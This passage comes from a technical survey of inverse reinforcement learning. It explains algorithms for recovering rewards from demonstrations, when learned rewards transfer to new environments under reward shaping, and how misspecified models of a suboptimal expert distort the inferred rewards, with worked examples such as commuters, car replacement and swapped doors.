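On the robot tasks, ML-IRL already comes close to the expert, so limiting the reward step adds fairly little. The maze is better evidence for PIRO. Some of the other baselines scored near zero even on standard tasks such as HalfCheetah, which suggests their settings did not suit the test. PIRO is also slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

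No study has compared PIRO and TRIRL directly, and their tests used very different numbers of demonstrations. TRIRL's theoretical result is more useful because it applies to the small policy steps that the algorithm actually takes.

### Reading the expert's later choices from the data

The value of an action depends on what the expert will do afterwards, which the usual inner loop works out again for every candidate reward. In 1993, the economists V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller pointed out that the data already show what the expert does later. Their method is called the conditional choice probability estimator, after the economists' name for a policy. Rawat and Rust set out the version for a reward that is a weighted sum of features φ:

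1. Estimate the expert's policy π̂ and the dynamics from the data, for example by counting.
2. For each feature, compute how much of it the expert will accumulate after each action, by solving the linear equations R(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γE[ R(s′, a′) ]. The average is over the next state s′ and the expert's estimated next action a′.
3. Solve one more set of equations for the future entropy, C(s, a) = γE[ −log π̂(a′ | s′) + C(s′, a′) ].
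4. Choose the weights w that make the recorded actions most probable under π(a | s) ∝ exp( w · R(s, a) + C(s, a) ).

R and C do not depend on the weights, so step 4 is an ordinary statistical fit that requires no planning. For the commuters, who make only one choice per trip, the method reduces to ln(0.8/0.2)/(20 − 25) = −0.277, the same weight that gradient descent approached.

With 1,000 states and 14 features, there are 15 sets of equations to solve. Each takes about a billion operations, so all 15 take about 15 billion. An outer loop that tries 200 rewards, using value iteration for each, takes about 550 billion.

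Errors in π̂ carry over into R and C, so the weights are noisier than those from the nested fixed point algorithm. The problem is worst for rare choices. If an action never appears in some state, its estimated probability there is zero, and the logarithm of that probability is infinite.

In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this loss by repeatedly using the fitted weights to compute a better estimate of the policy, then fitting the weights again. If this process converges, it gives the same answer as the nested algorithm. More recent versions estimate R and C from recorded transitions, without a model of the dynamics. Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 method that avoids the inner loop by using a different form of the Bellman equation and is reportedly up to a thousand times faster.

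### Learning one function for both policy and reward

IQ-Learn, published in 2021, searches over the soft action values Q instead of over rewards. Once we have Q, the soft Bellman equations give V and the policy, and rearranging them gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[ V(s′) ]

Every Q is automatically consistent with its own policy, so there is no search left to finish. The objective is to make the expert's total implied reward high compared with the value of the starting state:

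maximise E_expert[ Σ_t γᵗ ( Q(s_t, a_t) − γV(s_{t+1}) ) ] − E[ V(s₀) ]

where t counts from 0. As Chen and colleagues show, this is the same likelihood objective that other non-adversarial methods use, written in terms of Q. But if we collect the V terms, the objective becomes the discounted sum of Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t), which is the log-probability of the recorded actions. That is the objective of behavioural cloning with discounted steps. What IQ-Learn adds is a penalty on the implied rewards, which depends on where the actions lead and therefore brings the dynamics into the fit.

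Extracting a usable reward from Q is harder than extracting a policy. When outcomes are random, the formula for r averages V over the possible next states, which requires a model of the dynamics. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that IQ-Learn and GAIL leave Q undetermined in states and actions the expert never visits. When actions are continuous, the sum over actions in V becomes an integral, so these methods usually still train a separate policy network. In Chen and colleagues' tests, IQ-Learn scored 3,590 on Ant and 1,848 on Humanoid, well above cloning but far below the expert.

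### One classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces reward recovery to standard supervised learning. It starts from the reward log π(a | s), which, as shown earlier, reproduces the policy. Every other reward that fits the policy differs from this one only by shaping, so an extra condition can single out one reward.

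This condition, the normalisation, fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy μ:

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

The user must supply both μ and g. The simplest choice is an action whose reward is known in every state, such as doing nothing. The average could also come from a separate record of outcomes, such as the results of standard medical care. The algorithm, GenPQR, then has four steps:

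1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and let u(s, a) be the logarithm of its predicted probability.
2. Start with Q(s, a) = 0 everywhere.
3. For each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, compute the target u(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ_a′ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′). Fit a regression that predicts the targets from s and a, make it the new Q, and repeat until Q settles.
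4. Return the reward r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_a′ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

Step 3 evaluates the reference policy, which is fixed, so it never searches for a better one.

Suppose a household keeps or replaces its car each year. If it replaces the car, it starts the next year with a new car, and otherwise with an old one. Households replace 5% of new cars and 20% of old ones, and γ is 0.9. The table shows the rewards under two normalisations. One sets the reward of replacing a car to −2 to represent the price, and the other sets the reward of keeping a car to 0.

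| Car and choice | Replacing is worth −2 | Keeping is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| New, keep | 2.19 | 0 |
| New, replace | −2 | −2.79 |
| Old, keep | 0.63 | 0 |
| Old, replace | −2 | −1.23 |

Both columns predict exactly the same choices. In the first, a year with a new car is worth 1.56 more than a year with an old one. In the second, the two are equally good by assumption, which is hard to believe, but the mistake can't be detected from the data. If the dynamics stay the same, either column ranks any two policies correctly, and so does log π alone. The normalisation matters when the dynamics change, or when someone wants to interpret the numbers.

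The method also depends on accurate probabilities for rare actions. If the classifier estimated the replacement rate for new cars at 2.5% instead of 5%, the first column's reward for keeping an old car would double to 1.26. The error grows because the Bellman equation carries it through all future years. The method therefore works poorly when the expert nearly always takes the same action. The data must also cover the actions that the reference policy takes and the states they lead to.

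The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires a single reference action and learns mainly from the times the expert took it. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, GenPQR's mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 40 possible actions, GenPQR's error was below 0.5 and DeepPQR's was above 4. These tests used a synthetic problem that met the assumptions, including a correct normalisation.

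GenPQR is meant to recover a reward for use elsewhere. It does not improve on cloning for imitation in the original environment, because the soft-optimal policy for its reward is the cloned policy it started from.

### Planning roughly beyond a few steps

When the dynamics are known but the state space is huge, a planner that needs less computation may be enough. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how the route-planning system mentioned earlier handles hundreds of millions of states. A deterministic planner finds only the best route to the destination, which takes little computation. A stochastic policy like the one in maximum entropy IRL takes all routes into account and works better with imperfect demonstrations, but it needs much more computation.

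The system's algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, combines a stochastic policy with a deterministic planner. It uses the stochastic policy for a set number of steps, then the deterministic planner for the rest of the route. A longer stochastic horizon gives a more robust fit but takes more computation, while a horizon of zero leaves only the faster deterministic planner. The shortcut loses information about distant alternatives, because the deterministic planner assigns no higher value to a junction with ten good routes beyond it than to a junction with one.

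The team also compressed the road graph, split it by region so many computers could work in parallel, and started each calculation from a better initial guess. The 16 to 24% improvement in route quality came from all these changes together, so it does not measure the effect of the receding horizon alone.

### Choosing a method

If the learner can practise in a fast simulator, TRIRL is the strongest candidate here for learning both a policy and a reward. If only recorded data is available, the conditional choice probability estimator suits problems with few states and known features, while GenPQR suits larger problems where the normalisation can be justified. In the table, "coverage" means what the recorded or practice data must include.

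| Method | Simulator or live practice | Known dynamics | Coverage | Returns a reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | Yes | No | Practice near the behaviour that the reward favours | Yes, but often only a local one | A few trajectories dominate the estimate of Z |
| GAIL | Yes | No | Demonstrations of the usual states | No | Unstable training |
| TRIRL | Yes, with many steps | No | Enough data to train the classifier | Yes | Trust region too wide or too narrow |
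| PIRO | Yes | No | As little as one demonstration in tests | Yes | Slow updates or a poor policy optimiser |
| Conditional choice probabilities | No | Estimated from data | All relevant actions in each state | Yes, for chosen features | Noisy estimates of rare choices |
| IQ-Learn | Optional | Only to extract the reward | States and actions where Q will be used | Indirectly | Arbitrary values outside the data |
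| GenPQR | No | No, but needs recorded transitions | Reference actions and the states they lead to | Yes, given a normalisation | Wrong normalisation or a nearly deterministic expert |
| Receding horizon planning | No | Yes | Trips across the road network | Yes | Horizon too short to account for later alternatives |

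## Using the learned reward in a new environment

A policy learned from demonstrations is tied to the environment in which the expert acted. An inferred reward may also be useful in other environments, and advocates of IRL claim this transfer as its second benefit. Whether a reward transfers depends on what changes between the two environments.

### What can change

In the easiest case, only the start or the goal changes and the dynamics stay the same. For example, a driver may start at another junction or go to another shop, but each turn still leads to the same street as before.

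A new map is harder because it has none of the old junctions, so a reward stored as a separate number for each junction can't be used. Weights on travel time, tolls and left turns still apply, as long as the new city's drivers care about these features in the same way.

The hardest case is a change in the dynamics, where the same actions have different consequences. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is learned from demonstrations in city traffic. If the learned reward mixes the drivers' preferences with the way city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city and fail on country roads.

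### Why a perfect fit can still mislead

Take the expert's true reward r and any function h that gives each state a number. Reward shaping turns r into another reward:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[ h(s′) ] − h(s)

Over an episode, all the h terms cancel except −h(s₁), as long as h is zero once the episode is over. For example, the first step adds γh(s₂) on average, and the second step, discounted by γ, subtracts it. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

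Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that shaping is the only source of ambiguity when the expert is soft-optimal and the dynamics are known. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, there are 4,000 unknown rewards. The expert's policy determines only 3,000 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, and the missing 1,000 are the values of h. If the expert always takes the single best action, even more reward functions fit, such as one that gives 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for every other action.

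Shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal while the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. This also holds for new goals if the planner adds a known bonus for reaching them, because the h terms still cancel. In route planning without discounting, the episode can end at the new goal, since shaping adds the same h(goal) − h(start) to every route. The learned reward must still be accurate along the route, which is doubtful if no demonstration passed nearby.

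When the dynamics change, the terms stop cancelling, because the reward still contains the average of h over the old next states. An extreme case is the reward log π(a | s), whose soft-optimal policy is π under any dynamics, so it transfers exactly as well as a cloned policy. IRL has an advantage over cloning in a new environment only if something selects a better reward from those that fit the demonstrations.

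A small set of features can make that selection on a new map. A weighted sum of minutes and tolls is unlikely to have the form of a shaping term. But the net change in height, height(s′) − height(s), has the same total on every route between two places, so if it is one of the features, its weight can't be inferred from route choices. A wrong weight does not affect the route to a given shop, but it could affect the choice between a shop on a hill and one in a valley. Counting only the metres climbed avoids this problem.

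### Two rooms with swapped doors

A learned reward that fits the expert's behaviour perfectly can lead to a wrong decision when the dynamics change. In a small example, the left door from the start leads to room L and the right door leads to room R. Leaving L gives a reward of 1 and leaving R gives 0, with no discounting. The function h is 1 at the start and in L, and 0 in R and outside the building.

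| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left door, into L | 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Right door, into R | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Leave L | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Leave R | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Going left is worth 1 more than going right under both rewards. A soft-optimal expert goes left 73% of the time in either case, so no number of demonstrations can show which reward is the true one.

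Now someone swaps the doors, so that left leads to R and right leads to L. Under the true reward, going right earns 1 and going left earns 0. The shaped reward still gives 0 for left and −1 for right, so a planner that uses it goes left and earns a true reward of 0.

A smaller amount of shaping would have been harmless. If h is c at the start and in L, the totals after the swap are 0 for left and 1 − 2c for right, so the planner chooses correctly as long as c is below one half.

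The planner makes this mistake because the shaped reward attaches the penalty of 1 to the right door. If the penalty applied to arriving in R instead, the planner would take the right door after the swap. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics if it uses the next state that the learner actually reaches. But in the original building, the right door always led to R, so the demonstrations cannot show whether the penalty applies to the door or the room.

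### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on the state and not on the action. Both doors must then have the same reward, which forces h(L) = h(R). Shaping can still raise or lower the rewards in the two rooms, but only by the same amount. The reward in room L therefore stays 1 higher than in room R, so the planner chooses whichever door leads to room L.

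Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and all states are linked, the two rewards differ only by a constant. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The link condition matters in the two-room example, where L and R are linked to each other but not to the start. Suppose the learned reward is 2 too low in both rooms, giving −1 in L and −2 in R. A planner using this reward still chooses L if the doors are swapped. But if a builder adds a door from the start directly to the street, the planner takes it to avoid both rooms and misses the true reward of 1 in L.

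Links are enough when the dynamics are deterministic. When outcomes are random, different actions only need to lead to the same average h, and linked states can have different values. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this case, based on a result by Cao and colleagues. The test subtracts each action's transition probability matrix from the first action's matrix and stacks the differences. If the expert's reward depends only on the state, it is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank one less than the number of states.

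Fu and colleagues built the restriction into AIRL, short for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Like GAIL, it trains a discriminator alongside the policy, but the discriminator has a fixed structure:

D(s, a, s′) = exp( f(s, s′) ) / ( exp( f(s, s′) ) + π(a | s) )

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, g is the reward to keep, and h is a second network that accounts for the shaping. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s).

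Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, which in AIRL means that f = log π_E(a | s). With deterministic dynamics and a state-only reward, the soft Bellman equations give

log π_E(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

If all states are linked, matching the terms shows that g equals the true reward and h equals the soft value function, each up to a constant. If g could also depend on the action, it could absorb all of log π_E. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later analysis of AIRL, also restricts rewards to functions of the state to get the same guarantee.

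Fu and colleagues tested both versions on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new dynamics. The version with actions recovered a shaped reward, and a policy trained on it under the new dynamics did only slightly better than random.

In a harder test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. Under a new policy trained on the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. This policy scored 130.3 on average over five runs, well below the 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. But it did far better than the old GAIL policy, which had been nearly optimal for the undamaged ant and now scored −58.8.

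A state-only reward works less well when actions matter in themselves. On HalfCheetah, where the environment did not change, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the version with actions scored 1,840 and the expert 1,811. Rawat and Rust point out that state-only rewards rarely suit economics, where buying something has a direct cost.

### An action with a known reward

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. To see why this works, let a₀ be that action. A shaped reward keeps the known values only if

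h(s) = γE[ h(s′) ] after a₀, in every state s.

The largest absolute value of h is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, h must be zero everywhere, so only one reward fits. The classification-based method described earlier extends this idea from a single action to an average over actions.

The answer is only as accurate as the assumed reward. In the earlier car example, assuming that replacing a car is worth −2 fit the households' choices perfectly, and so did assuming that keeping one is worth 0. The table shows the share of old cars that households would replace after two changes, calculated with the soft Bellman equations.

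| Change | If replacing is worth −2 | If keeping is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| A subsidy makes replacing worth 0.5 more | 28% | 28% |
| Half of the new cars that households keep stay new for another year | 33% | 19% |

Both assumptions give the same forecast for the subsidy, because the dynamics do not change and the subsidy adds a known amount to the reward. For longer-lasting cars, their forecasts go in opposite directions. Under the first assumption, a new car is valuable in itself, so people replace old cars more often when new ones last longer. Under the second, keeping a new car benefits a household no more than keeping an old one, and replacements fall slightly.

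### Forecasting the effects of a policy

Economists call such forecasts counterfactual predictions. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when a government changes its policy, so a model that only describes their old behaviour may fail after the change. For example, the effect of a tax on financial transactions depends on how much investors want to trade, and economists cannot infer that from the investors' old decision rule alone.

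The car table shows that a forecast does not always need a unique reward. Rawat and Rust cite research identifying a broader class of counterfactuals that stay the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. The Danish tax reform described earlier is more complicated than the subsidy in the table, because the economists had to work out how the new taxes would affect the whole car market, including trade in used cars, and not just change one payment in the reward.

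Sometimes an action has a natural reference value. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang studied readers of fiction published in episodes. Their model sets the reward of stopping at zero because a reader who stops receives nothing further. They combined this assumption with AIRL to learn how readers value each chapter's text, then simulated other pricing schemes. They concluded that publishers could earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and making weaker ones free.

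Field experiments can test these models directly. Rawat and Rust cite this study and an earlier one by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour would change. These successes support the models' assumptions in those settings. To forecast behaviour under changed dynamics, a researcher also needs accurate new transition probabilities, and usually assumes that people know them.

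### Experts in two environments

Data from a second expert with the same reward but different dynamics can take the place of an assumption. Let x be the reward of the left door minus that of the right door, and let y be the reward for leaving room L minus the reward for leaving room R. A soft-optimal expert's choices give the log-odds of going left, which are x + y = 1 in the original building and x − y = −1 after the swap. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the doors have equal reward, and leaving room L has a reward 1 higher than leaving room R.

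An expert with a different discount factor can provide the same information. With γ = 0.5, an expert in the original building has log-odds of x + 0.5y. This expert would go left 62% of the time under the true reward and 73% under the shaped reward.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two soft-optimal experts. Each expert's policy determines the reward except for one unknown value per state. Equating the two expressions for the reward gives |A||S| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the solution is unique up to a constant.

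Their original condition is hard to check, so Rolland and colleagues turn it into a rank test. For each action a, they put I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are the transition matrices in the two environments. They then stack these blocks for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. They also give a version of the test for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This version is easier to satisfy when there are fewer features.

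Some ambiguity remains however many experts there are. Suppose the state includes the weather, which no action can influence. Adding a reward for sunshine never changes anyone's choices, so no demonstrations can identify it. Nor does it affect planning, as long as the learner cannot control the weather either. The ambiguity would matter if the experts were small investors, who cannot move a share price, and the learner were a large fund that can. Rolland and colleagues therefore also derive conditions under which a reward that fits two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment, even if it is not the true reward.

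A learner who can choose the environments in which to observe the expert may need only a few. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that if the learner can choose any environment, the number needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For more limited learners, the paper proposes choosing each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible.

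### When the data are limited

The rank test assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing the test does not guarantee that the learned reward will transfer when the policies are only estimates. In their example, actions have no effect on what happens next in one environment and very little effect in the other. Both experts therefore behave almost randomly, and a reward with the wrong sign fits their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward. The two environments pass the rank test, but the learned reward leads to poor behaviour in an environment where actions have large effects.

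They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment has its own set of possible shaping terms, and any two of these sets have the constants in common. The second principal angle, θ, measures how close the sets come to sharing anything else. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

C × ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

where C depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

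The bound is too loose to certify a reward in practice. With the usual entropy bonus, C contains the factors |A|^(2 + H) and exp(2RH/τ), where H = 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward, and τ is the weight on entropy. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and R = τ, the product of these two factors alone is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst-case guarantee and do not know how far it can be improved. The bound also gets looser as the expert becomes more consistent, because we learn how much worse the alternatives are from the actions the expert rarely takes.

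Their experiments support the role of the angle. Two experts crossed a grid in winds that blew in different directions, and the learned reward was then tested in a third wind or with the actions rearranged. It transferred better when the training winds were stronger, which made the experts' environments differ more.

With only one expert, a similar guarantee holds for small changes in the dynamics. If the new dynamics are close enough to the old ones, every shaping term that cancels in the old environment almost cancels in the new one. It is therefore more reasonable to transfer the reward to a robot with slightly worn joints than to one missing two legs.

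### Averaging over the rewards that remain

Sometimes there is only one expert, no action has a known reward, and a state-only reward is implausible. For this case, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways to choose a policy for a new environment. The simplest is to plan with any reward that fits the expert's behaviour, which works only if that reward happens to be suitable. A more cautious method is to minimise the largest loss over all the rewards that fit, but this can be too conservative and hard to compute.

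They prefer to minimise the average loss. As in Bayesian IRL, this only requires planning with the average reward, or centroid, but the set of rewards that fit is unbounded, so they first have to choose a bounded part of it to average over.

A common approach treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some expert policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. They correct the bias, derive formulas for the resulting centroids, and give an efficient algorithm to estimate them from recorded demonstrations.

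In the two-room example, the result of averaging depends on the range of rewards considered. Suppose that c, the amount of shaping, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average reward then has c = 0.5 and makes the two doors equally good after the swap. If c ranges only from 0 to 0.8, the average is 0.4 and the planner goes right. The average is a reasonable compromise when nothing else is available, but it adds no information about the expert.

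### Testing a reward before reusing it

A learned reward can fail to transfer because it is accurate only near the behaviour that the learner showed late in training, or because it encodes the old environment's dynamics. Fu and colleagues warn of the first problem, since a reward that keeps changing can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies. They therefore trained AIRL's discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the TRIRL tests described earlier, new policies trained on AIRL's finished reward did badly even on the undamaged Ant.

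A test should therefore start in the old environment and change the dynamics only afterwards:

1. **Retrain in the old environment.** Freeze the reward, discard the policy that trained alongside it, and train several new policies from random starting points. Compare them with held-out demonstrations and, where possible, with a direct measure of success such as distance covered or parts assembled. If they fail, the reward is not ready for any new environment.
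2. **Retrain in altered environments.** Change one thing at a time, such as a closed road, a heavier load or a weaker motor, beginning with small changes. Include at least one change that should reverse the expert's usual choice. Collect a few new demonstrations there if the expert is available.
3. **Compare with the cloned policy.** Run the old cloned policy in the same altered environments. If the retrained policies do no better, the reward offers no advantage for these changes.
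4. **Try other rewards that fit.** Add different shaping terms to the learned reward, using the old dynamics, and plan again in the altered environment. If moderate amounts of shaping change the decision, the demonstrations do not settle it, and the choice needs a justified assumption or more data.

The shaped reward in the two-room example passes the first test because going left is correct in the original building, but it fails the second when the doors are swapped.

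A poor result in an altered environment may also mean that the policy search failed. One way to check is to score a policy known to work there, such as a handwritten one, under the learned reward. If it scores higher than the retrained policy, the search missed a better solution. If it scores lower even though it does the task better, the reward is wrong. After the door swap, going right scores −1 and going left scores 0, so longer training would not help.

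## When the demonstrator is not optimal

A learned reward can also be wrong because the expert did not choose the way the algorithm assumed. An algorithm that assumes optimal choices has to explain every regularity in the behaviour through the reward. If a driver avoids a bridge because he wrongly believes it is closed, or a lorry driver avoids a road because of its weight limit, the avoidance looks like dislike of the bridge or road. Adding random noise to the model of the expert's choices can account for occasional slips, but not for an error that the expert makes in the same direction every time.

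Wrongly assuming that the expert is optimal does little harm if the aim is only to do as well as the expert. Feature matching achieves that even when the expert's choices were poor, though the learner may repeat the expert's mistakes. The assumption matters when someone wants to do better than the expert, plan in a changed environment, or find out what the expert wants.

### An omitted toll and an unknown noise level

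Suppose commuters choose between a 20-minute route and a 25-minute route, and only 20% take the faster one because it has a toll. The analyst's data omit the toll. With a reward of w per minute, the faster route's share is 1/(1 + exp(5w)). Fitting the 20% share requires exp(5w) = 4, so w ≈ +0.277, which implies that the commuters prefer longer journeys.

The fit is perfect, and more data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident. Suppose the commuters' true weight is −0.277 per minute. The five minutes saved then count for 1.39 in favour of the faster route, so the toll must count for 2.77 against it, as much as ten minutes of driving. On two free roads of 20 and 22 minutes, 64% of these commuters would take the faster one. The fitted reward predicts 36%, and a planner that used it would send them on the longest route available.

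Another ambiguity remains even when the data include every feature. Suppose there is no toll and 80% take the faster route. If we add a noise level σ to the model, the faster route's share becomes 1/(1 + exp(5w/σ)). A weight of −0.277 with a noise level of 1 gives 80%, and so does a weight of −0.554 with a noise level of 2. So the commuters may be fairly careful and mind delay a little, or careless and mind it twice as much.

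This ambiguity is often harmless, because doubling a reward does not change which policy is best. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the loss from assuming the wrong noise level. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so it is a hundred times smaller for a 10% error than for a 100% error. But the scale matters if a city wants to weigh these commuters' delays against a cost it measured separately.

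### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Most IRL algorithms use one of three models of how the expert chooses:

- **Exact optimality.** The expert takes only the best actions.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), as in Bayesian IRL, where β is higher for more careful experts. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Q* assumes that the expert will make no mistakes later.
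- **Maximum causal entropy.** The expert is soft-optimal, so the value of an action takes the expert's later randomness into account.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when an algorithm assumes one model of the expert's behaviour but the expert follows another. They assume unlimited data, allow any reward function, and use two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

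| Assumed model | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some probability and the best actions are the most probable | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong entropy weight, and others with no simple description | A wrong entropy weight |

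Boltzmann rationality allows for more mistakes than the other two, but it still requires the best action to be the most common one in every state. A demonstrator who usually makes the same mistake in some state violates this condition.

The two noisy models can also lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a driver at a fork can go left, where ten equally good roads lead to the shop, or right, where there is one road whose reward is lower by 1. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 goes left 73% of the time. In the maximum causal entropy model, the choice of ten roads adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the value of going left, so the model fits the 73% only if the reward on the left is 1.3 lower than on the right. A planner that picks the best route under this inferred reward goes right.

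None of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, since people often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily. For example, suppose a household can service its car at a cost of 10 or face a repair in two years at a cost of 12. Its discount factor is 0.9 per year, so the repair counts as 12 × 0.9² = 9.72. If its choices are soft-optimal, the household services the car 43% of the time. An analyst knows the cost of servicing and infers the cost of the repair. The last column is the analyst's forecast for a car that would need the repair immediately.

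| Assumed discount factor | Inferred cost of the repair | Predicted share servicing if the repair is due now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15.2 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 12.0 | 88% |
| 0.95 | 10.8 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 48% |

Every row fits the observed 43% exactly. A planner using the reward in the bottom row would never service a car, even one about to break down.

These theorems require exactly the right policies, and Skalse and Abate expected a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics to change the policies only slightly. But their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even a slightly wrong model of the expert's choices can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Restricting the reward class may exclude some of the rewards that cause this problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement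 Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which getting the expert's options wrong, as with the lorry driver, was sometimes catastrophic.

### Errors that are not random

Some behaviour does not fit any combination of reward and noise. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recorded 100 trips by a simulated driver with limited attention, who noticed some kinds of object more readily than others. The researchers looked for the reward, noise level, rate of random choices and discount factor that made these trips most probable. In a simple scenario with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, even the best combination did not capture the driver's behaviour.

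Modelling the bias directly can help. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats some apparently irrational choices as sensible for a person with imperfect memory, and infers the memory limits from behaviour. Its method assumes that both the person and the analyst know the dynamics. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human error assumes a fixed policy, and studies demonstrators who are still learning the task. Their early attempts may reveal more about what they had yet to learn than about their goals.

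A bias can even make a reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so an analyst can't tell from the choice which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The analyst can infer which reward is larger from this choice only if they know that the person is an optimist.

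### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

An algorithm might try to learn the expert's biases and the reward together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is the rule that turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward has a compatible planner, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is.

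For example, several pairs are compatible with a commuter who always takes the faster route:

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route | −1 per minute | Look for faster routes |
| Picks the worst route | +1 per minute | Look for slower routes |
| Follows fixed habits | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | Repeat the commuter's habits |

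The first two rows predict the same choice on every road, so watching the commuter on more roads cannot distinguish them. This makes the ambiguity worse than the one caused by reward shaping, which data from a second environment can often resolve.

A common response to this ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds very little to a program, so the pairs in the first two rows are about equally simple. The programs for the pairs in the last two rows are close to the minimum length, because any compatible pair must contain enough information to produce the policy, and these pairs contain little else.

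An explanation of human behaviour that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would need to cover how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument, because Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it only informally, and because program length varies with the programming language. But the sign reversal does not depend on this step, and it leaves at most a weak reason to think that the commuter dislikes delay rather than enjoys it.

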